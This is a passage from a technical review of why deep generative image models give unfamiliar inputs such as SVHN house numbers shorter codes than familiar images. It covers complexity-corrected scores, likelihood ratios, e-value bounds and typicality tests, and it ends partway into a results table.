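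The same thing happens with a single bell curve. Suppose a model has learned that a value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source produces values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The second source's values tend to fall nearer the peak, so their codes are on average 0.54 bits shorter than those for values from the learned distribution. For an image of 3,072 independent values, the difference would be about 1,660 bits.

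The formula agrees with several of the other measurements. It explains the asymmetry, since swapping the two sources reverses the sign. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour sets tested and SVHN the lowest, which matches the order of their likelihoods under the ImageNet model. The formula also implies that reducing an image's variance shortens its code, and moving every pixel value towards mid-grey did raise the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

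But the derivation needs strong assumptions. A quadratic approximation is accurate only near x₀, and real images lie far from the average image. Ignoring covariances leaves out the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are a large part of what an image model learns. The last step also treats each shift in a coupling layer as a fixed amount, although a network computes it from the other half of the values, so the claim about "whatever weights" is weaker than it sounds. The result also covers only constant-volume flows. In an ordinary Glow, the volume term has its own curvature, and PixelCNNs, VAEs and diffusion models have different formulas. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation. It is good evidence that low variance helps to shorten codes, but much weaker evidence that low variance is the only cause.

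### The densest images of diffusion models

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searches for the images that a model assigns the highest probability, rather than scoring existing datasets. Its sampler runs the usual generation process until the image reaches a chosen level of noise, then follows a deterministic path towards the most probable clean image consistent with the noisy one. An ordinary sampler would draw one of the consistent clean images at random. The path is exact only for Gaussian data, but on CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples drawn at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the image found by the new sampler.

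The resulting images depended on the noise level at which the path began. High noise led to blank images, moderate noise to cartoon-like drawings and low noise to blurry pictures. The models' training data contained photographs of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, but no cartoons.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across the original and blurred photographs, log density had a 97 per cent correlation with compressed file size. This link is central to one of the rival explanations.

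Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that such results don't depend on one training run. They trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the two gave almost the same log probability to each image. The probabilities varied widely, with sparse images highest and densely textured ones lowest. Changing an image's brightness had little effect, but raising its contrast lowered its probability, as the variance argument would suggest. The agreement between the networks rules out an accident of the training sample, but it doesn't show that their shared ranking is correct, since both had the same design.

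Two papers report a similar pattern. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable samples from a model of the same ImageNet images typically show single objects on plain backgrounds. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks real ImageNet photographs within each class. The top-ranked photographs of hammerhead sharks have simple compositions at low settings of a guidance parameter and more complex scenes at high settings, though this is only one class.

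Low density is also a poor indicator of whether an image's content is unusual. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) found that a diffusion model's likelihoods for 2,000 ImageNet photographs correlated poorly with two measures of how crowded each photograph's neighbourhood is in an image classifier's feature space. They also scored several kinds of image with DenseFlow, then among the best flow models for ImageNet. Real photographs averaged a negative log-likelihood of 3.4 and sketches only 1.2, although sketches are rare in the training data.

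### Does the inversion persist in recent models?

Image models compress much better than they did in 2018. Guth and colleagues list 3.81 bits per dimension for Glow on the small ImageNet images, 3.31 for a flow-matching model and 2.99 for TARFlow. They warn that details such as how the images were shrunk can shift these figures by half a bit or more. If weak models caused the inversion, it should have faded by now.

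Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN images shorter codes than CIFAR-10 images. The order improved when they trained the diffusion model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, which suggests that encoding pixels is part of the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a related failure in a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet.

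The most complete recent figures come from two tests of flows. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction from a noise image to a real one. Following those directions backwards turns an image into noise and gives the image's density. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a residual flow, in which each layer adds a change to its input that is small enough to undo. The table gives the AUROC of plain code length in both tests.

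| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | not tested | 0.880 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | not tested | 0.979 |

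An AUROC of 0.026 means that a random SVHN house number has a longer code than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than 3 of every 100 pairs. The asymmetry also persists, with near-perfect detection when SVHN is the training set. Between CIFAR-10 and CelebA, code length is a weak detector whichever is used for training, and is sometimes no better than guessing.

Surprisingly, Kim and Yoon's flow ranks most digits correctly on FashionMNIST against MNIST, although this was one of the two best-known inversions of 2018 and they list it among the recognised failures. The architecture may be responsible, but they also enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times, which changes what there is to encode. Resizing alone can change such results drastically. Bomatter and colleagues cite another detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the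 smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk. Until someone separates these factors, it is safest to assume that this inversion depends on the set-up, whereas the inversions involving SVHN have appeared with every model tried so far.

Bomatter and colleagues also scored damaged copies of CIFAR-10 images. Code length detected all four kinds of added noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast, so blurred and low-contrast images usually had shorter codes than intact ones. The result for reduced contrast fits the variance calculation. The result for blur fits it less well, because most of the variance in a photograph comes from broad areas of light and dark, which survive blurring. The loss of fine detail seems to shorten codes in its own right, and a formula that ignores correlations between pixels can't account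 for this.

The same pattern appears within a single dataset. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, CIFAR-10 images had both the shortest and the longest codes, and the ones with the shortest codes had plain backgrounds. The third prediction of the long-code position, that the most ordinary inputs get the shortest codes, therefore fails even without images from an unfamiliar source.

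In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) compared how different models rank the CIFAR-10 test images by density. The models included Glow, two older autoregressive models (PixelCNN++ and iGPT), and Guth and colleagues' diffusion-based model, which was trained on ImageNet. All of them placed smooth, plain images at the high-density end and busy images at the low-density end. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion-based model, despite their different training sets, and 0.75 between PixelCNN++ and iGPT.

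The one exception was DINOv2, whose scores had correlations close to zero with those of the diffusion-based model and the two autoregressive ones. DINOv2 learns image features and does not model density, so Lu and colleagues had to construct a density-like score from its features. They attribute the low correlations to the mismatch between CIFAR-10's tiny images and the large ones that DINOv2 trained on. The exception is therefore weak evidence about true density models.

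They also trained new models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density, which was the same busy picture for Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. The new iGPT ranked the test images by code length in almost the same order as the fully trained one, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 at two points in training. For Glow, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84. Models trained on one busy picture still gave their shortest codes to plain ones, so the order of code lengths within CIFAR-10 depends little on the content of the training images.

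## The view that code length measures complexity and needs a second code

Plain images get short codes even from models that never saw such images in training. One explanation is that code length reflects both the input's complexity and its mismatch with the model, and that complexity often varies more than mismatch. If so, an input's code length is of little use for detection unless the detector compares it with the same input's length under another code.

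### Entropy plus mismatch

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the identity that average code length is entropy plus KL divergence. It holds for any source, so it covers an unfamiliar source r as well as the training source q:

−Σ r(x) log₂ p(x) = H(r) + KL(r‖p)

The simple argument for flagging long codes makes a mistake here. Training fits p to q, so p is the wrong code for r, and a theorem that Grünwald calls the information inequality guarantees that the wrong code is longer on average than the right one. But the theorem compares two codes on the same source:

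−Σ r(x) log₂ p(x) > −Σ r(x) log₂ r(x) whenever p ≠ r

A detector compares the code lengths of inputs from two sources under one code. The theorem implies that house numbers take more bits under a code for photographs than under the best code for house numbers, but not that they take more bits than photographs under the code for photographs.

By the identity, unfamiliar inputs have shorter codes on average exactly when

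H(q) − H(r) > KL(r‖p) − KL(q‖p)

The unfamiliar source gets a shorter average code than the familiar one if its entropy is lower by more than its mismatch with p is higher. This can happen even if p models the familiar source q perfectly, as with the source that sends only A under Shannon's four-letter code.

An inversion on average does not guarantee an inversion for most pairs of inputs, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a step. Take a random familiar input and a random unfamiliar one, and let μ be the average amount by which the familiar code is longer. Let σ² be the sum of the variances of the two code lengths. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

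Pr(the unfamiliar code is at least as long) ≤ σ²/μ²

This also sets an upper bound on the AUROC of plain code length. If μ is 3,300 bits, as for CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow, and code lengths in each set have a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, the bound is 2,000,000/10,890,000, or about 0.18.

The explanation requires CIFAR-10 to have much more entropy than SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer this from the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's images, without measuring the entropy. Average code lengths from trained models can't confirm it because, by the identity, each is only an upper bound on the entropy of its source. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave a direct comparison of the two terms to future work, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

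They also accept that entropy may not be the full explanation. If familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar image a probability of zero, and therefore an infinitely long code, however simple the image is. Trained models don't behave like this, so their errors may contribute too. The identity also requires a density in pixel space, which images confined to a lower-dimensional surface don't have.

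A second code s removes the entropy term. If the score is the model's code length minus the length under s, its average over r is

KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖s)

H(r) appears in both average code lengths, so it cancels in their difference. The score separates the sources on average if this difference is larger for the unfamiliar source r than for the familiar source q. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem expect this to happen when p fits q well and s fits r about as well as it fits q, or better.

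### Sequences with a shorter description of their own

The idea of comparing two code lengths is older than the puzzle about images. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to describe "in itself" than with the best code for typical sequences. Describing a sequence in itself means using a universal code, one that adapts to whatever regularities the sequence contains and does nearly as well as the best code in some large class. With C_t(x) for the length under the typical code and C_a(x) for the length under the universal one, the test is

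C_t(x) − C_a(x) > 0

The test needs both code lengths. If typical sequences are fair coin tosses, every sequence of 1,000 tosses has a typical code length C_t of 1,000 bits, so a threshold on C_t can't single out a run of 1,000 heads. A universal code, however, can describe that run in a few bits.

Suppose that typical sequences contain 1s a third of the time, and a new one contains them two-thirds of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.918 bits per symbol, so the universal code gives 1,000 symbols of either kind about 918 bits, and C_a alone doesn't separate them. Under the typical code, each 1 takes 1.585 bits and each 0 takes 0.585, so the new sequence takes about 1,252 bits, which is 333 more than under the universal code before counting that code's overhead.

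For a sequence of l symbols, that overhead is about 1.5 log₂ l + τ bits. It encodes everything a receiver would need to decode the sequence: the proportion of 1s, the length of the sequence and a signal (τ bits) that the universal code is in use. At 1,000 symbols the overhead comes to 15 + τ bits, so the test flags the new sequence easily.

The test fails without this overhead, even though nobody intends to transmit the sequences. Høst-Madsen and colleagues considered a search for atypical stretches inside an endless series of fair coin tosses. If the universal code leaves out the bits needed to encode a stretch's length, every toss belongs to some "atypical" stretch with probability 1. If it includes them, the probability falls roughly as 2^(−τ). For a single sequence of l tosses, the false-alarm rate is at most 2^(1−τ)/l^1.5, or about one in 16 million for 1,000 tosses and τ = 10. The rate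 of decline with l stays essentially the same when the universal code can use a much wider class of patterns, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can predict.

Høst-Madsen and colleagues do not regard all such alarms as mistakes. They argue that casino security would want to investigate a gambler's long winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. An OOD detector has the narrower task of determining whether an input came from another source, so an alarm triggered by a lucky streak would be a false alarm for this purpose.

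### Maximum entropy coding

Atypicality suits strings of symbols better than continuous data. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, extend it to batches of continuous inputs. They choose a statistic, such as the covariances between the values in each input, and compute its average over the batch. They then base the second code on the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with that average. This code has the smallest worst-case expected length over all distributions that share the observed average. For means and covariances, the maximum-entropy distribution is Gaussian.

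The test repeats this for several statistics T and flags a batch when

−log₂ P_T(batch) + L(T) + N(T) + τ < −log₂ P(batch)

for at least one of them. Here P is the default distribution, L(T) is the cost of describing the value of the statistic, N(T) is the cost of saying which statistic the code uses, and τ sets the threshold. In their experiments they use a slightly more efficient version that adds up the probabilities from all the statistics, weighted by these costs.

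L(T) keeps complicated statistics from being chosen merely because they fit noise. Abolfazli and colleagues prove that the smallest detectable departure from P, measured by KL divergence, grows nearly in proportion to the number of parameters in the statistic and shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size. In their analysis, each parameter adds ½ log₂ M bits to the code length for a batch of M inputs. A full covariance matrix for inputs of 64 values has 2,080 parameters, which would add about 5,900 bits for a batch of 50. Abolfazli and colleagues therefore also try Gaussians in which most pairs of values have no direct link.

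For images, they first trained Glow on MNIST digits, so that familiar digits became roughly Gaussian, and applied the test to Glow's output. They compared it with a typicality test, which flags a batch if its average code length is unusually long or short. In batches of 50, both methods distinguished digits from clothing and from letters perfectly. Slightly altered digits were harder:

| Change to the digits | Maximum entropy coding, AUROC | Typicality test, AUROC |
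|---|---|---|
| Zoom factor from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.502 |
| Zoom factor from 1 to 1.1 | 0.788 | 0.944 |
| Brightness reduced to between 0.2 and 1 | 0.883 | 0.430 |

These results show that a second code can find differences that leave the average code length almost unchanged. They provide less evidence about the image inversions, because the experiments use digits as the familiar set, and with that choice plain code length already detects clothing. Abolfazli and colleagues also had to shrink the images to 8 by 8 pixels because the method inverts large matrices. Every input in a batch must come from the same source, so an operator who has to accept or reject one image at a time can't use the method as it stands.

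### Subtracting the length of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) apply the idea to single images in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, using ordinary lossless compression as the second code. To show that complexity drives code length, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images within square blocks, then enlarged the results to the original size. As the blocks grew from 1 to 32 pixels wide, the images went from pure noise to a single flat colour, and their codes under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 became steadily shorter.

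However, averaging random noise over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels also cuts its variance to a quarter, so the experiment fits the variance calculation of Nalisnick and colleagues just as well. Changing the contrast of images doesn't separate complexity from variance either. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows that lowering contrast also makes the compressed files smaller.

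Another of Serrà and colleagues' image sets separates the two explanations better. Each image is a single flat colour, chosen at random. With pixel values between 0 and 1, each value has a variance of 1/12, which adds up to 85.3 per colour channel over the 1,024 positions, compared with 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. The variance formula therefore predicts longer codes for the flat images, but their codes were much shorter, with an AUROC of 0.024 under Glow. This fits the complexity explanation, since flat images are about as simple as images can be.

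Serrà and colleagues measured complexity by compressing each image with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF, three lossless formats. Across 12 image sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Pooling sets that include extremes such as flat colours and pure noise tends to raise such correlations, so it is more telling to test compressed size alone as the detector. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, compressed size had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 of a trained Glow. On photographs of traffic signs, however, compressed size scored 0.356 and Glow 0.609, so Glow's code length carried some information beyond complexity.

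The proposed correction is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the model's code length, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an input as OOD. A compressor is a code, so it implies a probability s(x), and S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio s(x)/p(x), divided by the number of values. Compared with CIFAR-10 images, an SVHN image has a shorter code under the model, but its compressed file is shorter by a larger margin, so its score is higher.

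Here are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor:

| Unfamiliar set | Glow, code length | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, code length | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
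| CIFAR-10, test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the SVHN result without additional training, and the only choices it requires are the model and the compressor. It also improves detection of faces and traffic signs, whose codes were already somewhat longer than those of the training images.

The last two rows are less encouraging. Serrà and colleagues used the models' training images as the familiar set. New CIFAR-10 images should score 0.5, but with Glow they score 0.618, so some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 is barely distinguishable from unseen CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100 is not entirely unfamiliar, because the two sets share some kinds of animals and vehicles. Even so, a general-purpose compressor helps little when two sets of photographs are equally complex and differ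 mainly in their subjects.

Better density models improved detection in most cases. When Serrà and colleagues enlarged Glow in two steps, the AUROC of S rose from 0.765 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.641 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100, although it fell slightly on traffic signs. These results give some support to the prediction that better models make better detectors, but they apply to the corrected score rather than to plain code length.

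### A second code for the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) build the second code from the familiar data. They divide an input into a background part x_B, such as the black border around a shoe, and a semantic part x_S, such as the shoe. If the two parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and a large, easily predicted background can dominate the total code length.

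To isolate the semantic part, they train another model with the same architecture on damaged copies of the training data. In each copy, every value has a fixed chance, usually 10 to 20 per cent, of changing to a random different value. The damage destroys detailed structure but leaves broad statistics largely intact. If both models encode the background equally well, its contribution cancels in

log₂ p(x) − log₂ s(x) ≈ log₂ p(x_S) − log₂ s(x_S)

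where s is the background model. A low value marks an input as OOD, because training on undamaged data has not shortened its code.

Ren and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN++. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, which would explain why digits on a mostly black background had short codes. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Maps of individual pixels supported the explanation for clothing and digits, because background pixels contributed most to the plain likelihood and pixels on the objects contributed most to the ratio.

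"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" also tested a problem closer to practice, recognising DNA from unknown bacteria. An LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, learned fragments of 250 bases from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The unfamiliar fragments came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain code length reached an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent among bacteria and is often similar in related groups. The likelihood ratio was nearly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC to 0.755, higher than every classifier-based method in the comparison. The gain is useful, but the ratio still wrongly ranks about a quarter of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar fragments.

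As a control, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish intact training images from damaged ones and used its output as an OOD score. An ideal classifier of this kind would recover the ratio of the two densities, which the pair of models also estimates. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the trained classifier scored 0.455, while the pair scored 0.994. The ratio's success must therefore depend partly on how the two density networks behave on images unlike their training data, and the cancellation argument doesn't account for that behavior.

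### What a saving of t bits proves

Comparing two codes gives a guarantee that a single code length does not. If a second code s is fixed before the input is seen, and the input comes from the model p, then the probability that s saves at least t bits over p's code is at most 2^(−t).

The proof takes one line. Let A be the set of inputs on which s saves at least t bits, so that p(x) ≤ 2^(−t) s(x) for every x in A. Then

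Pr(A) = Σ p(x) ≤ 2^(−t) Σ s(x) ≤ 2^(−t)

where both sums run over A. The last step holds because the implied probabilities of any code add up to at most 1. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums. Grünwald proves the special case in which p is a fair coin, where the chance of compressing the tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. He also explains why the code must come first. After seeing the data, anyone can design a code that gives exactly those data the codeword 1.

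The ratio s(x)/p(x) is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that rejecting the hypothesis when an e-value exceeds 1/α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α. Setting α = 2^(−t) gives the bound above. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) states that when the hypothesis is a single distribution, every optimal e-value is a likelihood ratio of this kind. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the ratio as the payout of a 1-unit bet against p, so a saving of 20 bits corresponds to a payout of about a million units.

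A second code makes a large difference in the Glow measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues. The model trained on CIFAR-10 encodes SVHN images in about 3,300 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images, so a one-sided test on code length does not flag them. But the model trained on SVHN encodes the SVHN images in about 1,020 fewer bits than the CIFAR-10 model does. The probability that a sample from the CIFAR-10 model would show a saving that large is at most 2^(−1,020), or roughly 10^(−307).

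The bound limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar inputs the test misses. The average saving on inputs from r is KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖s), which is negative when s fits r worse than p does. For example, uncompressed storage uses 8 bits for every value. It saves about 23,900 bits on a random-noise image, which takes 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, but it would use far more bits than the model on a typical house-number image.

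The bound also applies to samples from the model, but an operator needs to know how often real familiar images will raise an alarm. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, stress that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to the distribution under which its average is known to be at most 1. Here that distribution is the model's, p, but real photographs come from q.

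The 2018 Glow uses 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, while the 2025 model of Shen and colleagues uses 2.50. With the newer model as the second code, a familiar image takes almost 3,000 fewer bits on average than under Glow. The bound would put the chance of such a difference at about 2^(−3,000), but differences this large would be common because Glow is an imperfect model of photographs. An operator therefore has to set the threshold from held-out familiar images, which controls the false-alarm rate on real data but gives up the 2^(−t) guarantee.

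### Does the second code decide what counts as an anomaly?

One objection is that choosing a second code means choosing which anomalies to look for. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on s(x)/p(x) is the best test when familiar inputs come from p and unusual ones from s. A second code trained on house numbers therefore detects house numbers, and an operator who knew to expect them could train a classifier instead.

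Using plain code length amounts to choosing uncompressed storage as the second code, which is best only if nearly all unusual inputs look like static. A general-purpose compressor at least gives more weight to images with smooth areas and repeated patterns.

An operator can also average many second codes. As with the five averaged Glows, this adds at most the logarithm of the number of codes to the code length under any one of them, or no more than 10 bits for 1,000 codes. The 2^(−t) bound still holds, and if the SVHN model is one of the codes, at least 1,010 of the 1,020 bits saved on house numbers remain. *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives* (2023) recommends a similar method called "quasi-universal testing", in which the second code averages over a family of models considerably richer than the one under test, for example models that predict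 each symbol from the previous two when the original uses only one.

An ideal code would exploit every regularity an input could have. The shortest computer program that prints the input would do this, but no algorithm can always find that program. Practical compressors each exploit some regularities and miss others, so the results depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC of Serrà and colleagues' score on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.974 with JPEG2000 but 0.787 with PNG. An operator without examples of the anomalies would not have known which compressor to use.

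Ren and colleagues' method requires a similar choice about how much to damage the data. They made it using other OOD data: images of letters for the clothing model, grey versions of CIFAR-10 for the photograph model, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model. None of these were the final test sets, and the paper also offers a way to use simulated OOD data, but for the headline results they had some guidance about what unfamiliar inputs might look like.

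The objection is therefore right about which anomalies the test can find, though a broad choice adds few false alarms under the model. Averaging more codes helps only if one of them compresses the unfamiliar inputs well. With PixelCNN++ and CIFAR-100, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for all three compressors. Doing better on such a pair would probably require a second code built from a much wider range of photographs.

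## The view that unusual inputs lie outside the typical set

A second code identifies inputs that have short codes only because they are simple. Another approach uses only the model's own code and treats inputs as unusual if their codes are too short or too long. On this view, a very short code is suspicious because samples from a high-dimensional source almost never have the shortest codes available. An image of a house number can therefore be detected with a CIFAR-10 model by its overly short code, and the mistake was to look only for codes that are too long.

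### Why samples avoid the densest point

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image x is proportional to e^(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖², the squared length of x, is the sum of its squared values. The density is highest at the origin, where every value is zero. But each squared value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared length has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of √6,144, or about 78. The origin's squared length is zero, about 39 standard deviations below that mean.

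The code for an image x is ‖x‖²/(2 ln 2) bits longer than the code for the origin. For an average sample the difference is about 2,216 bits, and it varies between samples by only about 57 bits. The density at the origin is therefore about 2^2,216 times the density at an average sample, but in practice no sample will fall near the origin.

Samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the origin, even though the density is higher closer in, because there is far more volume at that distance. Shrinking a thin shell there to half its size in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3,072. The density in the smaller shell is higher, but only by a factor of e^1,152, or about 2^1,662, so the smaller shell holds about 2^(−1,410) times as much probability as the larger one.

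Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. For a source with entropy H, the typical set contains the sequences of N independent draws whose average code length is within some tolerance ε of H:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log₂ p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

By the law of large numbers, this set holds nearly all the probability once N is large enough. In the Gaussian example, a single image is enough, because its code length is already a sum of 3,072 independent terms. With a tolerance of 170 bits, the typical set is a shell of points whose squared lengths are between about 2,837 and 3,307. This shell holds about 99.7 per cent of the probability and doesn't include the origin.

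Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that image models behave in the same way. Their FashionMNIST model had never generated an all-black image, despite giving it a very short code, and their CIFAR-10 model had never generated anything like a house number.

### The typicality test

Their test takes a batch of M images and asks whether its average code length is close enough to the model's entropy. It has four steps:

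1. Average the code lengths of the training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out familiar data. Record how far each batch's average code length is from the training average, in either direction.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99 per cent of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is further away than that.

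Entropy estimates based on samples from the model mostly worked worse than those based on training images, although samples would seem the more natural choice. This was because the samples' code lengths were more spread out. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test flagged at most 5 per cent of familiar batches. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

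| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

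The test detects the best-known inversions almost perfectly when it is given ten images at a time. It fails when the two sets have similar code lengths, as with the PixelCNN and NotMNIST. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average code length was closer to the training average for CIFAR-10 images than for new faces, so no threshold could have separated the two sets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the test flagged only about 20 per cent of batches of 150 images.

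Large batches help because the average of M code lengths has a spread √M times smaller than that of a single code length. Suppose code lengths are roughly normal, and those of unfamiliar images are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter than those of familiar ones, with the same spread. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test would then catch about 98 per cent of unfamiliar batches of ten, 32 per cent of pairs and 14 per cent of single images. The last figure applies when an operator has to judge each input on its own.

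The need for batches is also a reason for caution about the theory. If the code lengths of photographs varied by only 57 bits, as in the Gaussian example, the gap of 3,300 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN would make each house number easy to detect on its own. But the test with Glow flagged only 42 per cent of pairs of them. Assuming the same gap and roughly normal code lengths, this implies that the code lengths of individual CIFAR-10 images vary by nearly 2,000 bits.

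Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that the geometry of the typical set contributes little to these results. An ordinary t-test for a difference in mean code length did about as well as the typicality test, flagging 44 per cent of the SVHN pairs under the CIFAR-10 model. A test that follows the Gaussian argument more literally did much worse on the inversions. It maps each image to Glow's latent space and measures its distance from a sphere of radius √D, near which familiar images should lie. It flagged only 35 per cent of SVHN batches at M = 25, and no MNIST batches under the FashionMNIST model. This distance leaves out the volume term, which gave SVHN its short codes under the ordinary Glow in the 2018 measurements.

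### Testing for white noise

Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, kept the idea of typicality but looked for a property that can be checked on a single image. Their method subtracts an autoregressive model's prediction for each pixel value from the actual value and divides the difference by the expected size of the error, which gives a sequence of 3,072 residuals. If the model is right about familiar images, their residuals are white noise, meaning that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The residuals of an unfamiliar image should contain some structure that the model did not predict.

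The test measures that structure with the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

Q = D (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

Here ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l places apart. For independent Gaussian residuals, Q/L is close to 1. With D = 3,072 and L = 10, a single correlation of 0.2 raises Q/L above 12. For images, Wang and colleagues kept only the distances that link pixels in the same column, because correlations at other distances mostly add noise.

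They also give an example of an input that a typicality test can't detect. A pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2, repeated 1,536 times, forms a sequence with a squared length of exactly 3,072. That length is typical of the Gaussian, but the sequence is clearly not noise, and the white-noise test detects the repetition.

The next table compares AUROCs for single images. The two-sided score is the distance between an image's code length and the median code length for familiar images, which is the typicality test with a batch of one. The first three columns of results use deep autoregressive models. The last column applies the white-noise test to a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels.

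| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Code length | Two-sided | White noise | White noise, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
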